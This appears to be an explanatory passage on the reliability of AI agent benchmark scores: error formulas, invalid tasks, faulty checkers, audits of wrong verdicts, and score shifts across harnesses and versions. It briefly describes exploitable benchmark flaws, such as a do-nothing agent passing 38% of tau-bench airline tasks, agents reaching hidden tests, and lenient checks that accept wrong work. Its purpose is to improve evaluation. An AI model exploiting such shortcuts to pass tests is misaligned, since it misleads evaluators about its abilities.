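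The ThinkingBox paper gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. With $N$ runs per task, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \overline{\theta(1-\theta)}/N}{M},$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's true success rate on a task, $\tau^2$ is the variance of these rates between tasks, and the bar denotes an average over tasks. The spread between reruns reflects only $\overline{\theta(1-\theta)}$. More runs shrink that part and leave $\tau^2$ untouched.

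Sonnet's counts on Toolathlon give estimates of about 0.13 for $\tau^2$ and 0.10 for the other term. The standard error of the average is then 4.7 points with one run per task, 3.9 with three runs, and 3.5 with unlimited runs. After the first few runs, only adding tasks makes the average much more precise.

Repeated runs improve the precision of a benchmark score least when an agent's results are consistent. On ThinkingBox, running each task 20 times instead of once reduced the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.9 for Claude Opus 5, and from 2.2 to 1.6 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose results varied more from run to run. The repeated runs were also needed to see that the two models differ so much in reliability.

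The spread between reruns is the appropriate error to quote for claims about these 108 tasks, such as whether a change to the harness improved the score on them. The larger figure should be used when describing how well an agent handles this kind of work.

Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by eight points on Toolathlon. If each agent had faced its own random set of tasks, the standard error of that gap would be about 5.4 points, and the lead would be inconclusive. But both did the same tasks, and a task that is hard for everyone lowers both scores. Comparing the agents task by task removes some of this shared variation and usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap, so benchmark builders have good reason to publish the result of every task as well as the averages.

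All of these formulas treat the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool. But people write tasks in batches, and tasks in the same batch often share a company, a policy and a set of tools. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of its runs on ThinkingBox's retail tasks and 8.3% on its car insurance tasks. Across all 507 tasks, the model scored 32.1%, with a standard error of only 1.8 points. However, the tasks come from just five kinds of business, so that score would be a poor guide to how the model would do in a sixth.

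## Wrong verdicts and broken tasks

Adding runs and tasks reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a checker that rejects good work or a task that nobody could finish. These faults bias the score in the same direction every time, and a confidence interval doesn't reveal that bias.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the checker reports success if, and only if, the agent did the task. The score measures the ability only when both conditions hold:

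$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{does the task} \iff \text{passes the check}.$$

Each link can break in two directions. The table gives invented faults for the homework-grading task.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent can't do the task | The mail server lost a student's final submission | Too low |
| An agent without the ability can do it | A file in the workspace lists the right grades | Too high |
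| The checker rejects correct work | It expects "10" and the gradebook stores "10.0" | Too low |
| The checker accepts wrong work | It reads only the first five students' grades | Too high |

Real faults can be harder to classify. In some τ-bench tasks, a customer wants something that company policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the checker passes the run if the database is unchanged, so an agent that sends only empty replies also passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. The empty-reply agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35%.

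Zhu and colleagues use this as their example of poor task validity, since the agent needs no knowledge of ticket rules, but their detailed findings list it under outcome validity. In either case, the checker could be fixed by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't allowed.

An agent can score 38% by doing nothing. This doesn't mean every agent's score was 38 points too high, because an agent that looked up the policy and refused deserved to pass. Measuring how much the fault helped the GPT-4o agent would require reading its runs on the impossible tasks and counting those in which it left the database unchanged for the wrong reason.

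### What the checklist found

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how benchmarks report results. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, previously reported faults and their own experience building benchmarks. For tasks in applications, builders should confirm that no data remain from the previous run, that the agent can't reach the answers, and that a scripted solver can complete the task. The expected result should include every acceptable end state and cover data that the agent had no reason to change.

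Another recommendation is for builders to freeze the whole environment at release and avoid websites that keep changing. This would rule out *Odysseys* and *Everyday Bench*, which run on the live web because a frozen copy can't test the same thing. For them, the advice is better read as a warning about how quickly tasks become outdated.

The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts show that faults were common but not how much they mattered, since a fault in one task and a fault in every task both count as a missed item. The measured effects are more informative:

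| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent could reach the benchmark's tests | Up to 100% without doing a single task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
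| WebArena | Text matching ignores extra content, and the judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 tasks (28%) were broken, so the score of UI-TARS, the agent tested, was 28 points too low only if it would have passed all 13 had they worked. If it would have passed half of them, its score was 14 points too low.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the list to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that some of them had built, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Experienced builders can evidently miss large faults in their own work. The assessments describe the benchmarks as of early 2025, and some have changed since. For example, OSWorld's team released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

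### Reading 150 failed runs

The checklist lists places where a verdict could go wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined individual runs to see how often verdicts were wrong. They took public records of runs that had scored zero on five benchmarks: OSWorld-Verified, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (office tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for companies' internal services) and AssistantBench (questions to answer from the open web). They spread their sample of 158 runs across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. They used eight runs to refine the labelling rules and audited the other 150.

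Each run got one of four labels: the agent really failed, the checker rejected correct work, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled all 150 runs, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure on 74 of these runs and agreed on the other 30. When the two human groups agreed, their label was final, and when they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. Only the two models labelled the remaining 46 runs.

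Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The checker had rejected correct work in 16 cases (10.7%), and the task was broken in seven (4.7%). Another five verdicts were unclear.

| | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
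| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts on a book forum recommended a single book. It listed the five correct posts, but the checker still failed it. All five wrong verdicts on WebArena came from this kind of answer matching. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the computer's battery percentage, which no agent could have done because the virtual machine had no battery and the system folder that should have held the reading was empty. Most of OSWorld's other errors were valid solutions that its state checks rejected.

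Because AssistantBench uses the live web, its agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHA pages that blocked them. WorkArena had no detected errors, perhaps because its checks read specific records and fields in a system the benchmark controls. But 24 runs are weak evidence of a low error rate. If 12% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

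The confidence interval doesn't reflect uncertainty in the labels. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. The human groups agreed on 85.6% of these runs, which include all the runs the models disagreed on. So even people who can replay the whole run sometimes disagree about whether an agent did the task.

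A benchmark's mistakes are harder to find when it publishes only text logs. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of rejected work instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

The 15.3% shouldn't be applied to other benchmarks or agents. If 5 out of 100 tasks are broken, they account for 6% of the failures of an agent that fails 80 tasks, but half the failures of one that fails only 10. Failure verdicts on an unchanged benchmark therefore become less trustworthy as agents improve.

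Long tasks may also get more wrong verdicts than the shorter ones in this audit. If each of the roughly 27 checkpoints in an *OSWorld 2.0* task independently had a 0.5% chance of rejecting correct work, about 13% of perfect runs would be marked as failures.

### What these errors do to a score

Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate of $s$. Let $r$ be the share of failed runs in which the checker rejected correct work, and $b$ the share that failed on broken tasks. Crediting the rejected work and dropping the broken tasks gives a corrected score of

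$$s' = \frac{s + (1-s)\,r}{1 - (1-s)\,b}.$$

For a reported score of 40% and the audit's rates, this is

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.107}{1 - 0.60 \times 0.047} \approx 47.8\%.$$

Most of the change comes from the rejected work, which alone raises the score to 46.4%. The corrected score would be about 45% if both rates were at the lower ends of their confidence intervals, and about 53% if both were at the upper ends.

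The effect of wrong verdicts on a score depends on their kind as well as their number. WebArena and AssistantBench both had 21.7% wrong verdicts, but correcting them would raise a reported score of 40% to 53% on WebArena and 46% on AssistantBench. Correcting a verdict that rejected correct work adds a success, while removing a broken task only reduces the total number of tasks. On WorkArena, the score would stay at 40%.

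All these corrections raise the scores because Dong and colleagues sampled only failed runs. Their audit did not measure false passes, which are runs that the checker accepted although the work was wrong or missing. In the example, the corrected score would return to 40% if about 19% of the reported passes were false. Without an audit of passes, nobody can tell whether the original 40% was too low or too high.

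### False passes

There is good reason to expect some false passes in published results. Audits such as BenchJack (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*) have found that many popular benchmarks could be passed without doing the work, but they don't establish how many published passes are false.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. It tested whether the benchmark's checker gave the same verdict on the saved output, whether the answer came from work visible in the record, whether the agent's report was true, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions.

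The other 65 passes were not necessarily false. A pass was also rejected if nobody could rerun the checker offline, or if the agent's results on the task varied between runs. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs has still done the work correctly three times. On Terminal-Bench, where 42.2% of 180 passes met all the conditions, this variation was the main reason for rejection. The clearest sign of false passes is that some runs recorded as passes scored zero when Sediqin and colleagues reran the same checker on the saved output. Even in those cases, the first verdict could have been right if the saved files were incomplete.

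Another way to test a checker is to give it work known to be right or wrong. *Veritas* (2026) did this for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and the checkers for 27 of them accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In one task on patient survival, a solution passed with random numbers in place of the survival times. Another checker gave zero to work that used the standard syntax of SLURM, a system for scheduling jobs on shared computers. A second model tried to refute the suspected faults. Of the 158 that remained, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict.

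This suggests that an audit limited to failures misses lenient checks, which are the more common kind of checker fault, at least on this benchmark. But the figures count faults whether or not they affected a score. A fault changes a score only when an agent submits wrong work that a lenient check accepts, or solves the task in a way that a strict check rejects.

A faulty tool can also make a verdict wrong, even if the checker works as intended. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared 34 data-changing tools from four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions and confirmed seven defects. One of these is in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where a tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone plan even if the line is suspended. The checker passes test runs built to expose this defect, but fails the same runs once the tool is repaired. None of the benchmark's reference solutions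 triggers the defect, so its effect on published scores may be small.

A clinical benchmark has a more serious problem. When an agent requests a change to a record, the tool returns a success message but, by design, never changes the record. The checker then treats this message as proof that the change was made. The benchmark's success rate on such actions therefore measures whether agents sent the right request, as older function-calling tests did.

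### Using language models to find faults

Reading every run and checking script takes a lot of expert time. In April 2026, Tu and colleagues proposed giving much of this work to language models. In their tool, BenchGuard, a model works out what the request requires and compares the reference solution and checking script with those requirements. It also looks for missing information and technical obstacles, and merges findings that a single repair would resolve. The model must cite evidence for each finding and rate the finding's severity and its own confidence. A person then decides whether each fault is real.

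BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories with 14 subtypes:

- The reference solution uses the wrong method, the wrong data or the wrong output format.
- The checker tests something other than the request, rejects valid alternatives, has the wrong numerical tolerance or ignores randomness in the results.
- The request lacks essential information, contradicts another part of the task or asks for something impossible.
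- The environment lacks software, has wrong file paths or can't provide the resources that the task needs.

Tu and colleagues first tried it on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis that nine subject experts had helped review. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults. One task specified a file of heart recordings to analyse, but the reference solution used a different file. Another required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the checker looked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

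The tool helped find these 12 faults, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all faults it finds. BIXBench, the biology benchmark, is a fairer test because experts had independently corrected 24 problems in 50 of its tasks. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

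The tool's precision, the share of its reports that describe real faults, is less certain. The five models produced 383 reports on BIXBench, many of them duplicates, and 111 matched an expert's correction at least in part. Tu and colleagues reviewed the other 272 and found 24 that pointed to a strong possible contradiction, covering five separate problems. By this count, only about 35% of the reports pointed to a known or likely fault. They avoid calling such figures precision because the experts' list may be incomplete and an unmatched report can still be right. Sorting the reports took under an hour, so a high rate of false alarms is tolerable if a person makes the final decision.

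A bigger limitation for application benchmarks is that Tu and colleagues left web, operating-system and interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work. BenchGuard mainly reads a task's files. It could detect that a checker expects the wrong account code, but finding out that a website started blocking agents last week requires running the task.

A broader audit suggests that faults are common beyond science. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covered 168 benchmarks in nine fields and reported critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks. Expert reviews and faults reported by outsiders supported its findings. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. Removing broken tasks should raise scores, but so would removing difficult tasks that the auditor mistook for faulty ones.

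### Checks before release

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how to look for these faults before publishing a benchmark. Once a task was ready to run, a coding agent wrote tests for its scoring rules and for the expected ways of solving it. Two people, working independently, then completed the whole task and checked that the request and the environment contained what they needed, that the checkpoints covered the main work, and that the weights were reasonable. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, and the team read their runs for solutions that the task's author hadn't foreseen. Any disagreement led to a revision, and the team dropped tasks that remained impossible or ambiguous.

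Each step catches different faults. Human solvers would soon have noticed that OSWorld's virtual machine had no battery. They are less likely to expose a checker that rejects an unusual but valid solution. If one solver in ten would choose that solution, there is an 81% chance that neither of two people does. Ten further successful runs, by agents that vary as much as people do, would lower the chance of missing the fault to 28%. But agents built on similar models may all choose the same route, so ten runs of one agent are less likely to expose the fault than a few runs each of several agents.

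Successful runs can't expose a lenient checker, because correct work passes whether or not the checker is lenient. The checker should also be tested on wrong end states, including some that are nearly right. In the homework task, for example, it should reject a gradebook with one grade based on an old draft, one with a student missing, one with the correct new grades but the first assignment's grades wiped, and the untouched starting state. It should accept a correct gradebook whether the agent filled it in by hand or with a script. Kadu and colleagues similarly tested their checker on damaged records.

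*OSWorld 2.0* tested its language-model judges on three states from each of 20 tasks, captured partway through agents' runs or added by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human judgements on 98.5% of the checkpoints, and the weakest of the four judges on 93.0%. These rates are high for single checkpoints, but errors add up. If a task had five such checkpoints and the errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get all five right about 93% of the time and the weakest judge about 70%. This supports using code for most checks, as the benchmark does.

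Zhu and colleagues recommend two tests that take less work and work on any benchmark. The first is to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, which would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately. The second is to look at surprising results in early trials. If strong agents keep failing a task that seems easy, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. On ThinkingBox, the tasks to review first would be any that every model failed in all 20 runs.

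Checks made before release lose their value if parts of the benchmark later change separately. Suppose a team updates the reimbursement portal to require a new account code but leaves the old code in the checker. Every correct claim will then fail, although both parts worked when the team tested them. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore versions the tasks, websites, platform code and virtual-machine images together. A release file lists the exact version of each part, and every run records which release it used. *OSWorld 2.0* corrects faults in a new release and leaves the old one unchanged.

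Live services can't be versioned this way because their owners change them without notice. Dong and colleagues recommend retiring stale tasks, but maintainers first have to detect them. They could regularly rerun a solution that used to pass and suspend the task if the solution now fails.

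## Comparing scores across versions, harnesses and dates

In March 2026, Li and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.2% on their Toolathlon leaderboard. In May, Anthropic reported 56.8% for the same model on the same 108 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 54.6% on the leaderboard, which is 7.4 points above the leaderboard score for Opus 4.6 but 2.2 points below Anthropic's figure. For the leaderboard, Opus ran in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and GPT-5.4 ran in Toolathlon's default harness. Anthropic used its own harness and a frozen copy of some live data. It also set reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, to the highest level.

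Two scores are directly comparable only if several things match:

- The tasks need the same requests and checkers, and the services behind them need the same data. Anthropic estimates that freezing Toolathlon's financial data and software images raised its scores by about three points.
- The agents need the same harness, the same tools and the same permission to ask questions. In LHAW, permission to ask (along with a warning that details might be missing) took Claude Opus 4.5 from 47% to 78% on the MCP-Atlas requests.
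- The limits on steps, tokens and time have to match, as does the reasoning effort. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a leading agent, OB-1, whose makers had to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. It came first again.
- Both testers have to count in the same way. They need the same measure, a similar number of runs and the same rule for runs that break off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the company Zapier counted a run as a failure on its AutomationBench whenever the model's safety filters stepped in. In Anthropic's own tests, another model took over the task.

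Who ran the test also matters. A developer knows which settings suit its model and chooses which results to publish. An outside tester has less reason to favor the model but may run it in a harness that lowers its score. Princeton University's *HAL* team, which runs an independent leaderboard, first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in a harness called CORE-Agent. The model scored far higher in a harness built on Claude Code, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

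Comparing a developer's score with a public result is a useful check on the developer's set-up. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3% with Anthropic's set-up and 51.8% on the public leaderboard.

### Toolathlon, from 38.6% to 80.6%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Toolathlon score in October 2025, at 38.6%. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 80.6%, but on a different test, Toolathlon-Verified. Li and colleagues released this final edition in June 2026, after people had reviewed the requests, the expected answers and the checkers. The team also published reference runs by eight models, so that others can replay them and check whether their own copy gives the same verdicts.

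Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 on both editions, and Sonnet 4.5 on the original. With these results, the rise can be split into four steps:

| What changed | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's set-up instead of the Toolathlon team's (Sonnet 4.5) | 38.6% | 41.0% | +2.4 |
| Opus 4.8 instead of Sonnet 4.5 (original edition) | 41.0% | 59.9% | +18.9 |
| Corrected edition instead of the original (Opus 4.8) | 59.9% | 79.9% | +20.0 |
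| Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 (corrected edition) | 79.9% | 80.6% | +0.7 |

About half of the 42-point rise came from the corrected tasks. Opus 5 had two more successes than Opus 4.8 in 324 runs, which is no evidence that it is better at this kind of work.

The corrections had such a large effect because many of the original tasks were impossible. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic put the share at roughly a quarter, which would cap any honest score at about 75%. If Opus 4.8 passed the possible tasks at a constant rate, that rate was

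$$\frac{59.9\%}{0.75} \approx 79.9\%,$$

the same as its score on the corrected edition. The exact match is partly luck, since "a quarter" is a round figure, but it suggests that the repaired tasks are about as hard as the others. It also changes the picture of the first results. Sonnet 4.5 never passed 52 of the 108 tasks in October 2025, and perhaps half of those were impossible. The number may have been smaller then, because some tasks depend on live services and could have broken later.

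How much of the gain comes from better models and how much from better tasks depends on which change is counted first. If Sonnet 4.5's score had also risen by a third on the corrected edition, it would have been about 55%. Better models would then account for about 25 points of the gain and the corrections for about 14. Impossible tasks lower scores and also shrink the gaps between agents, so the original edition understated how much the models had improved.

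Even on the corrected edition, the Toolathlon team and Anthropic got different results. The team's leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 at 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.6%, while Anthropic got 79.9% and 74.7%. Anthropic attributes the difference to runs for which the team's harness produced no record, which the leaderboard counts as failures. This happened in 11 of Opus's 324 runs and eight of Sonnet's. Excluding those runs raises the leaderboard's scores to about 78.9% and 73.4%, which accounts for more than half of each gap. The remaining point or so is within the usual variation between runs.

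### OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

When Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 revision, fixed more than 300 faults and moved the test to Amazon's cloud. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on this revision, and it scored 83.4%.

The rise from 12% to 83.4% reflects better models, repaired tasks and a much higher step limit. Xie and colleagues stopped their runs after 15 steps, while Anthropic allowed 100 and used 361 of the original 369 tasks. It would be risky to conclude from the 83.4% score that Opus 4.8 outperforms people by 11 points, because the people worked on the unrevised tasks.

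Changes to Anthropic's own harness also affected scores. Before testing Opus 4.8, the company fixed a fault in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen, and raised the limit on the model's output per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then reran its older models and found that it had been underreporting their scores. LLM Stats, a site that compares models, lists 78.0% for Opus 4.7 and 83.4% for Opus 4.8, a gain of 5.4 points. Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% in the improved harness, so the newer model gained only 0.6 points.

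By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the official board, and the best agent of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The entry for Fable 5 gives a standard deviation of 0.0, but this comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure the model's consistency.

Scores then fell again on OSWorld 2.0. Later systems have scored higher than Opus 4.8 did in the benchmark team's June 2026 tests, but their developers tested them under different conditions. The table draws on Anthropic, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard of published results.

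| OSWorld 2.0 | Partial score | Tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the benchmark team |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | not given | Run by Anthropic, average of five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | Run by OpenAI on an offline subset, with simulated delays and the best effort level |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
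| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |

Anthropic's system card calls Opus 5's 70.57% a success rate, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists it as a partial score. Yutori is almost certainly right, because if Opus 5 had completed 70.57% of the tasks, it would have beaten the newer Fable 5.1 by nearly 29 points. A reader who took the figure as a success rate and compared it with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would think that the completion rate had more than tripled in a month.

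The order of the middle rows is also uncertain. OpenAI reports 65.7% for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol under the simulated delays, but Yutori lists the same model at 62.7% without mentioning the delays. If the same conditions also added three points to Astra's score, Astra would fall slightly behind Opus 5 without them. Partial scores can also understate differences in completed tasks. Fable 5.1 leads Simular Sai by 4.9 points on the partial score but by more than 13 on completed tasks.

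Some of the rise since June is very likely real, because four systems from three developers all beat Opus 4.8's partial score by more than 15 points. Its size is less clear, because Fable 5.1, which completed twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8, was tested with modified tasks and grading. On Toolathlon, correcting the tasks alone raised one model's score by 20 points.

### WorkBench: 24 models in one harness

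The cleanest way to measure progress is to run old and new models on the same version of a benchmark, in the same harness. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) did this in June 2026 with 24 models released since March 2023. WorkBench dates from 2024 and has 690 office requests, such as booking a meeting or reassigning an overdue task. The agent has 26 tools for a calendar, an inbox, a customer database, a task board and website statistics. A script compares the final state with the expected one.

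In 2024, the best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. Its harness had to extract each action from the model's free text, and badly formatted actions caused many of the failures. The new harness uses structured tool calls for every model. Completion rates with this harness were 97.7% for Claude Fable 5, 96.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 69.0% for GPT-4o and 31.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9% for Fable 5.

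Styles and Miller had also corrected the benchmark. Some of the faults they found are easy to picture:

- The checker rejected correct charts because the file name contained a different end date from the expected one.
- A request to postpone a meeting by two hours broke a rule in the same request that no meeting may end after 6 p.m. An agent that rightly refused would fail.
- Agents had to give a task to the person with the fewest tasks, but the search tool returned at most five results and no other tool listed the people.

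The corrections affected between 8% and 14% of the tasks. To measure their effect, Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both editions, and it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the new one. Fable 5's 97.7% should therefore be compared with 57%, which attributes about 41 points of the gain to better models, instead of the 55 points between the published figures. The six-point difference between GPT-4's published 43% and the 49% in the rerun is unexplained, but the change of harness is a likely cause.

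The 41-point rise may still overstate real progress. WorkBench and its answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and there is no secret set of tasks to test for this. Styles and Miller therefore treat the rise as an upper limit. But memorised answers alone would not easily explain why GPT-5 scored 84.3% while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and 70.4%. These drops are also a reason not to use a model's release date as a stand-in for its ability.

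### How much the harness changes

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the harness, whereas WorkBench varied only the model. They wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and ran 12 models in five harnesses. Each model had three attempts per task at each of three effort levels, for 53,100 runs in total. The table gives pass@1 for the five best models and the average of the 11 models that ran in every harness.

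| ShellBench, pass@1 | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

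The averages differ by only 2.4 points, and Koc and colleagues conclude that the harness had little effect. This holds for the average, but the effect on a single model can be large. Compared with their scores in Claude Code, Muse Wonder Full scored 18 points higher in Pi and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11.5 points higher in Hermes. Gains and losses partly cancel out across models. Chua also found a seven-point gap between two harnesses on HandsOffBench.

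Which model scores highest also depends on the harness. Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code, and Sol comes first in OpenClaw. The three models' overall averages differ by only 1.1 points, but a leaderboard with only one harness would show a clear winner.

Koc and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the choice of harness. Across 11 models, the model accounted for 95.7% and the harness for 0.4%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and harness, and from chance. Among the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the harness's rose to 16.5%. The model's share is higher across all 11 because some of them are very weak, and the gap between weak and strong models is much larger than the other differences. The figures for the top five are therefore more useful to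 someone choosing between the leading models.

Part of the harness effect comes from how attempts are scored. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files behind the choice. With Sol as the model, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the runs without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first. The top four harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another, so their order means little. OpenClaw's first place was by only 0.01 points, and several members of the team work on OpenClaw.

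The experiment can't show which part of a harness helps or hurts, because each harness has its own prompt, tools and software. But the agents did behave differently across harnesses. In Claude Code, they made 59% more tool calls than their own average, and runs cost $0.51 on average, compared with $0.29 in Pi.

Reasoning effort mattered more than the harness for some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at the lowest level to 48.9% at the highest, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 38.3% to 52.9%. Astra gained only 4.2 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. Opus 5.5 therefore trailed Gemini by about 22 points at the lowest effort but only about three at the highest. Both comparisons are valid, but readers can't tell which one a published score belongs to unless its effort level is reported.

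### High on the old test, low on the new one

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified and completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0 within the same few weeks. Agents may have become good at jobs that take a person two minutes but still fail at jobs that take hours. The older test may also have stopped measuring what agents find hard.

There is good evidence that agents have improved at short tasks. Fable 5 beat GPT-4 by about 41 points on the corrected WorkBench, and Opus 4.8 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 19 points on the original Toolathlon in Anthropic's harness. Neither gain came from a change of tasks. But short tasks in a benchmark are tidier than those in an office. WorkBench's inbox has 500 emails, and Styles and Miller point out that a real one has thousands, including spam.

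There is also evidence that older tests no longer separate the strongest agents. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are only 0.7 points apart on Toolathlon-Verified, which makes them look equally good at work across applications. But on AutomationBench, which has business workflows in 47 simulated applications and ranks models on secret tasks, Anthropic reports 26.0% for Opus 5 and 17.0% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's AutomationBench score was 15.5% in May, so these scores shift a little too, but by much less than the nine-point gap between the models.

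As agents approach the maximum score on an old benchmark, its broken tasks and faulty checks cause a growing share of their failures, so further gains become small and hard to interpret.

Designers set the difficulty of a new benchmark with current agents in mind. For ShellBench, an automated review of each task's difficulty and fairness included trial runs by Sol and Opus 5.5. A low first score is partly the result of such choices. OSWorld 2.0's score is also low partly because a run must pass all of about 27 checkpoints to count as complete. The drop from 83.4% to 20.6% therefore doesn't measure how much ability agents lose when work gets longer.

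The evidence supports both explanations. Agents got much better at short tasks, and as they did, those tasks became less useful for telling agents apart or predicting how they would handle longer work. When builders release a new edition of a benchmark, they can keep old and new scores comparable by running a few of the same models on both editions. Running just one model on both editions of Toolathlon showed that about half of the apparent progress came from the repairs to the benchmark.
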